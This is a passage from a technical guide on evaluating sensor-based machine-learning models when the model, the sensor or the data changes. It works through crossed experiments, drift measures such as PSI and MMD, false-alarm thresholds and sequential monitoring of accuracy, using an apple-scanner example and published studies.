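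A before-and-after comparison can also include changes unrelated to the model or sensor. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) describes models that recognised 95 underground segments by their magnetic signatures. After nearly three years, one group's precision, averaged over the segments, had fallen by 47 percentage points. But 53 of the segments were absent from the new data and automatically scored zero. Excluding them reduces the drop to 23.4 points, and also accepting a neighbouring segment as correct reduces it to 2.1. The drop caused by real change in the signatures lies somewhere between those two figures.

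### Running every combination

A *crossed experiment* tests every object with every combination of model and sensor. The engineer scans the same 2,000 apples with old and new units, as in any paired capture, and stores the raw spectra. She then runs both models on every spectrum. Running the second model adds almost no work because scanning takes most of the time. She uses several units with each detector so that she doesn't mistake a quirk of one unit for a property of the new design.

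The old model may not accept the new detector's data, for example because the new detector measures at different wavelengths. The engineer then has to convert the spectra, and the result depends on both the old model and the conversion. The engineer can roughly estimate the accuracy lost in conversion by converting old spectra to the new format and back, then running the old model on them.

Suppose the four accuracies are as follows.

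| | Old sensor | New sensor | Effect of the new sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 94% | 90% | −4 points |
| New model | 95% | 93% | −2 points |
| Effect of the new model | +1 point | +3 points | |

If the engineer changes the model first, accuracy rises by 1 point, and changing the sensor then lowers it by 2. If she changes the sensor first, accuracy falls by 4 points, and the new model then recovers 3. The total is −1 either way, but the share due to each change depends on the order. The *interaction* measures this dependence: 93 − 95 − 90 + 94 = +2. The new model raises accuracy by 2 points more on the new sensor than on the old one.

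Averaging over both orders gives +2 for the model and −3 for the sensor, which sum to the observed −1. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the general form of this average, the *Shapley value* from game theory, to divide a change in performance among several causes. Adding a third cause, such as a new lamp, requires averaging over six orders and running eight combinations.

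The averages add up, but they assign half of the interaction to each cause by convention; nothing in the data requires an equal split. No customer experiences the averaged +2 either. The relevant figure is +1 for deciding whether to update scanners that still have the old detector, +3 for deciding whether to return new units to the old model, and −2 for judging the new detector as sold, with the new model. The maker should therefore report all four accuracies, even if it also provides a summary.

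The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. If the new model had reached 97 per cent accuracy on the old sensor and 95 per cent on the new one, the interaction would still be +2 points. But the new sensor would raise the error rate from 6 to 10 per cent with the old model and from 3 to 5 per cent with the new model. Both are increases of two thirds, so there would be no interaction if the sensor's effect were measured as a ratio of error rates.

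To find the uncertainty, the engineer calculates the interaction separately for each apple, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the result is +1 for 7 per cent of the apples, −1 for 5 per cent and 0 for the rest. The mean is +2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.77, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5. This interval accounts for variation from the choice of apples, but not from the choice of units or randomness in training.

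The crossed design also fits guidance on medical devices from the US regulator, the FDA. The December 2024 version covers plans for future changes, including retraining on new data and accepting signals from new makes or models of equipment. It recommends comparing each change individually with the unmodified device, discussing how one change affects another and describing their cumulative impact. For the scanner, that means comparing 95 and 90 with 94, then reporting the interaction and the final 93. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), still calls for an assessment of the changes' impact.

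The interaction was far larger in a published crossed experiment. In *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset*, Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2023) scanned 44 samples of dog skin tumours on five slide scanners, trained one model on each scanner's images, and tested every model on all five scanners. They scored each model by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area the two cover, then averaging over the classes. Each model scored between 0.82 and 0.86 on its own scanner. On other scanners, the model trained on Aperio CS2 images lost at most 0.08, while the one trained on Pannoramic 1000 images lost up to 0.38.

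The probable reason is that the Pannoramic sets everything outside the tissue area to pure white. Its model may have learned that background is white, and it misclassified the dust and shading in other scanners' images. Average colour and sharpness did not reveal the problem, because the Pannoramic's images resembled the CS2's in both. With only nine test samples and apparently one training run per scanner, the exact losses are uncertain. Even so, they are easier to attribute to the scanners than the differences in an earlier dataset, which divided 200 breast-cancer cases among four scanners. Wilm and colleagues point out that those differences could also come from the choice of cases.

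### Adding units and retraining runs

To find out whether the next unit or the next retraining would give similar results, the engineer needs several of each. Sugar content is the easier output to analyse because it is continuous. She chose the two detector designs and the two model versions deliberately, so she estimates their effects and interaction directly, as in the table above. She treats the apples, the units of each design and the retraining runs of each version as random samples. Within each combination of design and version, the model is

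reading = mean + apple + unit + run + apple×unit + apple×run + unit×run + remainder

Each term after the mean is a random deviation with its own variance. The standard deviations below are invented, in per cent sugar.

| Term | Standard deviation | Meaning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.20 | Apples differ in sugar, which the scanner is supposed to detect |
| Unit | 0.20 | A unit reads high on every apple with every model, so subtracting a constant corrects it |
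| Run | 0.10 | A retrained model reads high on every apple and unit |
| Apple × unit | 0.15 | A unit reads high only on some apples, such as red ones, so a constant correction fails |
| Apple × run | 0.12 | Retrained models disagree about particular apples on every unit |
| Unit × run | 0.05 | A unit's offset depends on the model, so its correction goes out of date at the next update |
| Remainder | 0.06 | A retrained model misreads particular apples on particular units |

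As before, the engineer has to scan some apples twice with the same unit. Otherwise, an error in placing the scanner looks like an apple × unit effect, because all the models receive the same stored scan.

With one unit per design, a difference between designs cannot be separated from a difference between units, and the same applies to one run per version. With two of each, the terms can be estimated, but only very roughly. Two runs per version leave two degrees of freedom for the run variance, so the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation extends from half the estimate to about six times it. Five runs per version narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.9 times the estimate, and eight units per design give 0.7 to 1.6 times for the unit term. These are best cases, because the interactions add some noise. The unit × run term is easier to estimate because it uses all the pairings,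 with 14 × 8 = 112 degrees of freedom.

Eight units per design and five runs per version are therefore a reasonable minimum. With 200 apples, that means 3,200 scans and 32,000 model outputs, plus the repeat scans. Showing that two versions are equivalent can take more runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines a comparison with two runs per training method. That comparison had about a 3 per cent chance of establishing that the methods' average AUCs differed by less than 0.01. An 80 per cent chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

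A larger test set reduces only the noise from the choice of test items, so it cannot replace the missing runs. Adding runs does not correct for an unusual test set either. If all the test apples come from two orchards where the new model does well, the advantage will appear in every retraining run. Knopov and Shvai note that the scatter between runs does not reveal this kind of interaction. Resampling the apples accounts for chance in picking them from those two orchards, but measuring how the model performs on other orchards requires apples from them.

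Once the engineer has estimated the variances, she can calculate an experiment's precision before running it. With a unit standard deviation of 0.20 and eight units per design, the difference between the scanner designs has a standard error of at least √(2 × 0.20²/8) = 0.10, however many apples she scans. Halving this minimum would require 32 units per design. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of software agents trained in a simulated grid world, makes the same kind of calculation with training seeds and maps in place of units and apples.

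A single summary of these variances can mislead. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) uses a reliability coefficient, which divides the variance between the test objects by the total variance. For the table above, the coefficient is 1.44/1.533, or 0.94. At an orchard with more uniform apples (standard deviation 0.40), it would fall to 0.63 even with the same scanners and models.

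### Working from field logs

Often both the model and the sensors have been replaced before anyone thinks of running an experiment. If the units stored their raw spectra, the maker can *replay* them by running the old model on the new units' scans. Suppose the old model gets 90 per cent of these right and the new model gets 93. The new model then improves accuracy by 3 percentage points on the new sensors. Running the new model on the old units' scans shows its effect on the old sensors in the same way.

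Replay does not isolate the sensor's effect, because the remaining fall from 94 to 90 per cent was measured on different apples. Suppose 5 per cent of the apples were browned before the exchange and 15 per cent afterwards. The old model's accuracy fell from 95 to 93 per cent on sound apples and from 75 to 73 per cent on browned ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) uses midpoint values to separate changes in accuracy within classes from changes in the mix of classes. The change within the classes, weighted by their average shares, is 0.90 × (−2) + 0.10 × (−2) = −2 points. The change in the mix, weighted by the average accuracies, is −0.10 × 94 + 0.10 × 74 = −2 points. So half of the 4-point fall came from the larger share of browned apples. The other half may still include the effect of differences between apples of the same class.

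Glucose monitors provide examples of holding the sensor data fixed while the algorithm changes. *A Prospective Multicenter Evaluation of the Accuracy and Safety* reports that applying an updated algorithm to the raw data from an earlier trial of an implanted sensor reduced the average relative error from 8.8 to 8.5 per cent. Showing that this gain was more than chance requires a paired analysis and recordings that nobody used to tune the update, as it would for any two versions tested on the same data.

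Two versions of a model can also run side by side on live signals. Babaya, Noso and colleagues (2024), in *Glucose values from the same continuous glucose monitoring sensor significantly differ*, compared 19,819 pairs of simultaneous readings from 13 patients, with each pair produced by the first- and third-generation algorithms from the same sensor. According to their fitted line, a first-generation reading of 70 mg/dL, the threshold for low glucose, corresponds to about 78 mg/dL with the third generation. The newer algorithm also recorded significantly less time below the threshold, although the patients' actual glucose was the same.

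Replay assumes that the log holds exactly what the model received. The maker can check this by replaying the new model on its own log. If any result differs from the stored output, the log is missing something. Replay also assumes that the model did not influence which scans entered the log. If the scanner requests a second scan whenever the model's confidence is low, the two versions would have produced different logs, and the number of scans per apple will probably change at the update. The model can also affect which apples have known true answers. If packers cut open only flagged apples, nobody finds the browned ones that the model missed. A large difference between the percentages of flagged and unflagged apples with known answers is a warning sign, and cutting open a random sample avoids the problem.

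If the update has not yet gone out, the maker can use a *staggered rollout*, sending it to randomly chosen groups of units in different weeks. Suppose accuracy rises from 94.0 to 94.5 per cent in the first group but falls from 94.0 to 93.5 in units still waiting, because late-season apples are harder. The update's estimated effect is 0.5 − (−0.5) = +1 percentage point. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, 2019) covers how many units should have switched by each period when a change is hard to reverse. The best share of switched units rises in equal steps if the change affects only one period, and rises more slowly at first if its effects last longer.

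This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the update. That assumption is doubtful if the groups were already moving apart before the update, or if repeating the calculation with a false update date a month earlier also shows an "effect". The calculation also assumes that updating one unit does not affect another. For example, a packer with two scanners might start sending difficult apples to the updated one, which would change the spectra on the other scanner the same day.

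The maker can also keep a random selection of units, with both old and new hardware, on the old model for the whole season. This fills all four cells of the table under field conditions. The comparison is valid only if the selected units see the same kind of apples as the rest, and it fails if customers can opt out. Differences between the groups' spectra, or between their accuracies before the update, would show that the groups are not comparable. If accuracy varies between customers with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average accuracy of 50 such units has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The drawback is that customers with new hardware and the old model get 90 per cent accuracy instead of 93.

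Without replay or random assignment, the maker has to estimate the missing combinations of model and sensor. Zhang and colleagues do this for shifts in the data by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions. Their method requires knowing which variables influence which, because the same fall in performance can fit two different causal explanations. It also requires every new condition to have occurred in the old data, so it cannot account for spectra that only the new detector produces.

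### When the new training data comes from the new sensors

So far, the two changes have been separate decisions. But the maker may retrain the model because the detector has changed, using scans from the new units. The new model then differs from the old one because it has learned from both newer apples and a different sensor.

The interaction can be much larger than either average effect. Suppose the old model gets 94 per cent right on the old sensor and 90 on the new one, while the new model gets 91 and 95. The new sensor lowers accuracy by 4 points with the old model and raises it by 4 with the new one, so its average effect is zero. The new model's effect is −3 on the old sensor and +5 on the new one, an average of +1. The interaction, which is the difference between those two model effects, is +8. Someone who saw only the averages might deploy the new model on units with the old sensor,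 where it would lower accuracy by 3 points.

A crossed test of these two models cannot show whether the newer apples or the newer sensor made the difference in training. To separate the two, the maker has to scan the new training apples with old units as well and train a third model with those scans in place of the ones from the new sensor. Comparing the third model with the old one shows the effect of the newer apples, and comparing it with the new one shows the effect of the sensor used for the training scans. Each of the three models needs several retraining runs. These comparisons are impossible if the new training apples spoiled before anyone scanned them with an old unit.

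Training on scans from both detectors should reduce the interaction. In the lung-cancer study by Carloni and colleagues, training with three scanner types improved consistency across six test scanners by 27 per cent. But old scans alone may not be enough. If most browned apples in the training data come from new units and most sound ones from old units, the model can learn to treat signs of the new detector as evidence of browning. The maker can prevent this by scanning sound and browned apples in the same proportions with both detectors.

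## Measuring the shift between training data and field data

Often nobody has scanned the same apples with both the old and the new scanners. The maker then has only two sets of spectra, one from training and one from the field, and rarely has laboratory results for the field set. It can still measure how far the distribution of inputs, P(X), has shifted.

Such a measurement does not identify the cause, because smaller apples and an ageing lamp can change the same wavelengths. Banks have the same problem when they check whether loan applicants still resemble those a credit model was trained on. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that the usual measures cannot distinguish a change in the customers from a change in how a characteristic is recorded. Comparing inputs also misses concept shift that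 does not change the spectra, such as a stricter rule for browning.

The engineer can narrow down the cause by choosing what to compare. If two units scanned apples from the same crates in the same week, a difference between their spectra probably comes from the units. If one unit's spectra change from month to month, the cause may be the fruit or instrument drift, and scanning a white tile helps tell which.

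### Measures for one wavelength

Suppose the engineer looks at the absorbance at a single wavelength. She divides the range of readings into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training scans. In the field, the same bins hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the scans. In the table, q is a bin's share of the training scans, p is its share of the field scans and a is the average of the two. F and G are the cumulative shares, which count all scans up to a given reading.

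| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | largest gap between F and G | 0.20 |
| Population stability index (PSI) | Σ (p − q) ln(p/q) | 0.23 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, field from training | Σ p ln(p/q) | 0.11 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ Σ p ln(p/a) + ½ Σ q ln(q/a) | 0.028 |
| Wasserstein distance | area between F and G | 0.50 bins |

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* is 0.20 because 50 per cent of the training scans fall in the first two bins, compared with 70 per cent of the field scans. Engineers normally calculate it from unbinned readings. It is good at detecting shifts in the bulk of the readings but poor at detecting changes at the extremes. If only the highest 5 per cent of the readings rise, the statistic cannot exceed 0.05, however far they rise.

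The *population stability index* (PSI) is 0.23, the sum of contributions of 0.070, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.137 from the four bins. The bin that lost most of its scans contributes more than half of the total. PSI is therefore sensitive to thinly filled bins, and it becomes infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the samples. Software often avoids this by replacing zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. If a bin held 10 per cent of the training scans and no field scans, it would add 0.46 to the PSI with a replacement of 0.001 and 0.69 with 0.0001.

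The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* depends on the direction of the comparison. The divergence of the field data from the training data is 0.106, and the reverse is 0.122. The first is especially sensitive to field scans in regions where the training data had few examples. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) shows that PSI equals the sum of the divergences in the two directions.

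The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each of the two samples with their average, so it stays finite when a bin is empty. Its maximum is about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Its square root, here 0.17, is the Jensen-Shannon distance, though some papers use that name for the divergence itself.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance the readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is half a bin. It is in units of absorbance when calculated from raw readings, so it is easy to compare with the differences between sensors measured on a tile.

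Only the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the Wasserstein distance depend on the order of the bins. If the field shares were 40, 10, 30 and 20 per cent, the other three measures would stay the same. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would fall to 0.15 and the Wasserstein distance to 0.20 bins, because fewer readings would have moved far.

### Measures for whole spectra

Two wavelengths that used to rise and fall together may start to vary independently, while the distribution at each one stays the same. Detecting this requires comparing whole spectra. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) does so with a similarity score k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical spectra and close to 0 for very different ones:

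MMD² = average k between field scans + average k between training scans − 2 × average k between a field scan and a training scan

If these averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, MMD² is 0.06. The result depends on σ, since all spectra seem unrelated if σ is too small and alike if it is too large. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set σ to the median distance between scans and judged the result with a *permutation test*. In this test, the engineer mixes the two samples, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives an MMD² at least as large as that of the original split.

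She can also train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Rabanser and colleagues trained one on half of each sample and tested it on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 200 test scans, an accuracy of 60 per cent is almost three standard deviations above chance. The classifier also ranks the scans, so the engineer can look at those that least resemble the training data. However, it may rely on a difference unrelated to sugar or browning. For example, it could be right nearly every time just because new firmware rounds the readings to fewer digits.

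### PSI when nothing has changed

Two samples from the same distribution never have exactly the same shares, so PSI is above zero even without a shift. Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo worked out its approximate behaviour, which *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) uses to set thresholds. With n and m independent observations and B bins, PSI without a shift behaves like

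(1/n + 1/m) × a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom.

The mean of a chi-squared variable is its number of degrees of freedom, which is 9 for ten bins. With 200 observations in each sample and no shift between them, PSI therefore averages (1/200 + 1/200) × 9 = 0.09. It exceeds 0.10 about 35 per cent of the time, and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 0.17.

Most users rely on fixed cut-offs instead. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. A value below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 means the model may need rebuilding. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* reports much stricter limits of 0.02 and 0.10. Under those limits, a sample of 200 scans with no real shift would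 usually be classed as having at least a moderate one.

Whether a shift reaches a fixed cut-off on the population stability index (PSI) can depend on sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples with ten bins and compared them with a fixed reference. With 50 observations, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6 per cent of samples when there was no shift, and in 54.6 per cent when the true PSI was 0.10. With 500 observations, that same true shift reached the cut-off in only 0.03 per cent of samples. A cut-off of 0.25 is supposed to let a shift of 0.10 pass, so the small samples that reached it were false alarms.

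In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Raj Shekhar Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on US census records with 14 features. Every daily batch came from the reference data, so all alarms were false. With ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. At 100 records, the chi-squared formula predicts about seven alarm days if the features are independent and any one of them can trigger an alarm. Rare values in the census data probably explain the gap, because the formula relies on every bin being reasonably full.

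When bins are sparse, simulation gives a more reliable threshold. For a fixed reference, Du Pisanie and colleagues describe drawing random samples of the planned size using each bin's share of the training data, calculating PSI for each sample, and setting the threshold at the value that only 5 per cent of the samples exceed. If the reference is itself a small sample, the engineer has to simulate its variation too.

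Other measures also average above zero when there is no shift. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) derives the same formula for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, multiplied by one eighth, which gives an average of about 0.011 for ten bins and 200 scans per sample. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic averages about 0.087 for samples of this size, and its 5 per cent threshold is 1.36 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.136.

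### Size and significance

A significance test shows whether sampling chance could easily explain a difference, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter. With 20 scans in each sample, the PSI of 0.23 from the four-bin example would be unremarkable, since the average without a shift is 0.30. With 200 scans in each, chance would produce a value that high less than once in 20,000 comparisons, even though the estimated size of the shift is the same.

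Very large samples make trivial differences statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 bank customers whose share of men rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15 per cent, so a difference this large would be rare if nothing had really changed, yet the PSI is only 0.0001. They also suggest reporting the *overlap*, found by taking the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adding them up. It is 99.5 per cent for the bank customers and 80 per cent for the apples, so a fifth of the field scans would have to move to another bin to restore the training shares.

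Potgieter and colleagues build a tolerance into the test. The user sets how far any bin's share may move, and the test raises an alarm only if the data show a larger movement. Their statistic is Σ (p − q)²/q. With ten equal bins and 1,000 field scans, it has to exceed about 0.017 to show that anything has changed. If the maker tolerates a change of two percentage points in every bin, the threshold rises to about 0.07. The maker still has to choose the tolerance, and a change in the bins has no fixed relation to a change in the sugar readings.

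### What to compare, and for how long

The reference sample should represent conditions in which the model is known to work. The training data may be a poor choice. If the maker deliberately included many browned apples, for example, the data from every packing shed will appear to have shifted from the first day. A better reference is a period of field use in which someone checked the model's results against laboratory measurements. For a seasonal product, the reference should come from the same part of the season as the data being compared with it, because apples in October differ from apples in April every year.

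A moving reference, such as the previous week, can miss gradual changes. If a lamp fades by 0.2 per cent a week, no two neighbouring weeks differ noticeably, but after a year the total is about 10 per cent. A fixed reference detects this, but it also keeps triggering alarms about changes the maker has already examined and accepted. The maker therefore has to replace the reference occasionally and record the date.

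The engineer also has to choose a *feature space*, the form in which she compares the samples. She could use the raw spectra, a compressed version or the model's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues introduced artificial shifts, such as noise, rotation and missing classes, into sets of small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Comparing the classifier's output probabilities worked best overall. With 200 images, this method detected 51 per cent of the shifts, while a pixel-by-pixel comparison detected 41 per cent.

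Comparing both outputs and raw spectra is useful. Outputs can hide a shift if many different spectra lead to the same result, or if readings rise for some apples and fall for others. Raw spectra can reveal an ageing lamp before it affects any result, though the software's smoothing may remove the effect entirely. The reference outputs have to come from scans the model did not train on, since a model's confidence is often higher on its training examples.

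Window length is the number of field scans in each comparison. Rabanser and colleagues detected 54 per cent of the large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of the small ones. Longer windows, however, delay the alarm and dilute a recent change. If the shift in the four-bin example begins halfway through a window, its PSI is about 0.05 instead of 0.23, because for small shifts PSI grows with the square of the change in each bin's share.

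Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested shift detectors on short windows of aerial photographs. They trained three image classifiers on one public collection, then applied them to the matching classes in two others, AID and UCMerced. Eight detectors from two open-source libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, compared the classifiers' internal features in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with longer windows. For one classifier on UCMerced, the Cramér-von Mises test, a relative of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, detected most shifts even with 16 images, while a detector based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of difference between distributions, needed more images. This ranking did not always hold, because the same detector behaved differently with other classifiers and collections.

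Almansour and Tonguz measure success by the share of shifted windows that raise an alarm, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100 per cent. Choosing a detector also requires knowing its alarm rate on unshifted windows at the same settings. As they acknowledge, the collections differ in several ways at once, so the results do not show how well any detector would find a change of camera alone.

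They also tested methods that score each image separately, without waiting for a window of images. With one classifier, the *Mahalanobis distance* separated the collections best. It measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, after allowing for correlations. It gave a shifted image a higher score than an unshifted one 77 per cent of the time, but a threshold that flagged 95 per cent of the shifted images would also have flagged 85 per cent of the unshifted ones.

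### Many tests and dependent scans

Testing a hundred wavelengths every day at the 5 per cent level produces about five false alarms a day. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 per cent here. For two samples of 200 scans, this raises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold from 0.136 to about 0.204. There would still be at least one false alarm on up to 5 per cent of days, or about 18 days a year. A manufacturer that monitors 3,000 units separately would get up to 150 false alarms a day, so it has to decide how many it can investigate and set the level accordingly.

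Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests with this correction detected shifts about as well as MMD. Singh recommends the correction when stability matters most. He reports that it greatly reduced false alarms in his census simulation, but his tables list the same number of alarms with and without it.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for spectra, since neighbouring wavelengths give much the same information. A permutation test can account for this overlap. The engineer repeatedly shuffles whole spectra between the two samples, records the largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic among the hundred wavelengths each time, and compares the maximum from the original samples with these values.

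All these tests assume that the scans are independent, but scans from one unit share that unit's deviations and often come from the same few orchards. Suppose the field sample contains 200 scans from each of five units, and 5 per cent of the variance in a reading comes from differences between units. The 1,000 scans then estimate the average reading only as precisely as 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.05), or about 91, independent scans would. A test that treats all 1,000 scans as independent can report a highly significant shift when the five units differ only slightly from the rest.

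One remedy is to shuffle whole units in the permutation test instead of single scans. If each sample comes from five units, the ten units can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. Swapping the two groups gives the same distance, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8 per cent. With three units in each group, the minimum is 10 per cent, so no shift could be significant at the 5 per cent level. More scans from the same units would not lower these minimums. Successive scans from one unit can also resemble each other because a packer works through one crate at a time. Rabanser and colleagues left such correlation over time as an open problem.

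### Shifts in a semiconductor factory

Chip factories use models much as the apple scanner does. Measuring the finished structures on every silicon wafer is slow and expensive, so engineers estimate the result from sensors in the processing equipment, a practice called *virtual metrology*. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets from an etching process, with 899 and 5,798 wafers, and reported both covariate shift and label shift. In their plots, representative sensor signals rise over the months, and the measured dimensions of the etched structures move towards larger values.

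The plots come without a distance or a test for either shift, so they do not show how large the shifts are compared with ordinary variation. They also cannot show which type of shift occurred. If P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, P(Y) usually changes too, and a pure label shift usually changes P(X). Changes in both the signals and the dimensions are therefore compatible with covariate shift, label shift or concept shift.

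Prediction errors can also indicate a shift. Choi and colleagues trained four fixed models on the earliest quarter of the wafers and tested them on the latest 60 per cent. On the smaller dataset, all four had an R² between −0.59 and −0.66, worse than predicting the average of the later wafers every time. The team's method, which learns from each wafer's true value after predicting it, reached 0.96. Without the part that corrects for recent average errors, including those of each machine and chamber, its R² fell to −0.44. These results suggest concept shift, in which the same sensor signals come to correspond to different dimensions. But a fixed model that extrapolates badly to unfamiliar signals could produce similar errors.

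### Does a larger distance mean a larger loss of accuracy?

Flovik (2024), in *Quantifying Distribution Shifts and Uncertainties for Enhanced Model Robustness*, concludes that the measured shift between training data and new data is at least a useful indicator of model error. He trained a small neural network to predict the pressure of an ideal gas from its temperature, volume and amount. He tested it on simulated data for nine real gases, whose pressures he calculated with the van der Waals equation, which corrects the ideal gas law for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them.

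| Test data | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Average error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas, held out | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Neon | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Helium | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Methane | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| Carbon dioxide | 5.49 | 3.30 |
| Xenon | 6.11 | 3.55 |

Over all ten test sets, the correlation between divergence and error is above 0.99. But the inputs (temperature, volume and amount) had the same distributions for every gas, so apart from sampling noise, the divergence can only come from the pressure, which the model is supposed to predict. In the field, the maker would have the inputs but not the pressures, and a comparison of inputs would show no shift for any gas.

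The correlation is also close to inevitable, because divergence and error both measure how far a gas departs from the ideal gas law. At the average conditions in the experiment, the pressure is 7.39 atmospheres for an ideal gas and 7.14 for xenon, a difference of 3.4 per cent. The model still predicts the pressure of an ideal gas, so its average error on xenon is 3.55 per cent.

In a second experiment, Flovik kept the ideal gas law but changed the distributions of the inputs. The divergence rose from 0.26 to 1.20 and the error from 0.26 to 0.60 per cent. This change is closer to what happens in the field, but the experiment compares only two datasets. It also shows that divergence and error have no fixed relationship, since helium in the first experiment had a larger error at less than half the divergence.

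Rabanser and colleagues found large, detectable shifts that did no harm. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from angles within one half of a full turn and tested it on photographs from the other half. The tests clearly detected the difference, but accuracy did not suffer. They also detected a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The p-value was below one in a billion, yet they classed the shift as harmless based on their accuracy check.

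More generally, a distance calculated from images alone cannot predict differences in how much accuracy classifiers lose. When the three aerial-photograph classifiers moved from their original collection to UCMerced, their accuracy fell by 13.8, 10.3 and 7.4 percentage points. The photographs were the same for all three, so any distance calculated from them alone would also have been the same.

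## Judging whether a shift has harmed accuracy

A large distance between training and field spectra may not reduce accuracy, so the maker has to measure accuracy separately. The most direct way is to cut open a random sample of field apples and count how often the browning flag was wrong.

Suppose a field trial at release found that the flag was right for 92 per cent of apples, and the maker wants to know if accuracy falls to 89 per cent. The engineer accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. She needs

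n = (1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 × √(0.89 × 0.11))² / 0.03²

which is about 560 labelled apples. She raises an alarm if the flag is wrong for 56 or more of them. A model that is still 92 per cent accurate would make about 45 mistakes, and one that has fallen to 89 per cent about 62. Detecting a fall half as large takes about 2,100 apples.

The formula treats the 92 per cent as exact. If that figure came from a trial the same size as the new sample, the trial and the sample would each need about 1,180 apples. A sample of 560 also gives little information about browned apples. If 2 per cent of the fruit is browned, the sample contains only about 11 browned apples. Overall accuracy would not reveal much either, because it falls by only 0.6 percentage points if the model goes from catching 90 per cent of browned apples to catching 60 per cent.

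### Checking more than once

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to a single check. If the engineer tests a fresh sample every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. If she tests a running total instead, false alarms accumulate more slowly because successive totals overlap. A false alarm is still eventually certain if she never stops checking.

She could make each check stricter than the last, for example by allowing half of the 5 per cent at the first check, a quarter at the second and so on. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried this on simulated data and found that the confidence bound did not tighten as the data grew. The number of standard errors needed for an alarm grows roughly with the square root of the number of checks, and the standard error shrinks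 at the same rate, so the two cancel.

A *sequential test* allows repeated checks while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. It tracks the money of an imaginary bettor who starts with €1 and bets that the model's error rate has risen from 8 to 11 per cent. Every wrong flag multiplies the money by 0.11/0.08 = 1.375, and every right flag multiplies it by 0.89/0.92 = 0.967. If the error rate is still 8 per cent, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair and the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the bettor plays. The engineer can therefore check after every apple and raise an alarm at €20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false one. If the error rate really is 11 per cent, reaching €20 takes roughly 550 apples on average, so continuous checking has little downside in this case.

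This simple bet requires choosing the 11 per cent in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, updated with each label, with a stated probability that every interval contains the true value at that moment. Their test computes an upper bound on the original error rate from labelled test data and a running lower bound on the field error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The method works for any loss with fixed limits, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

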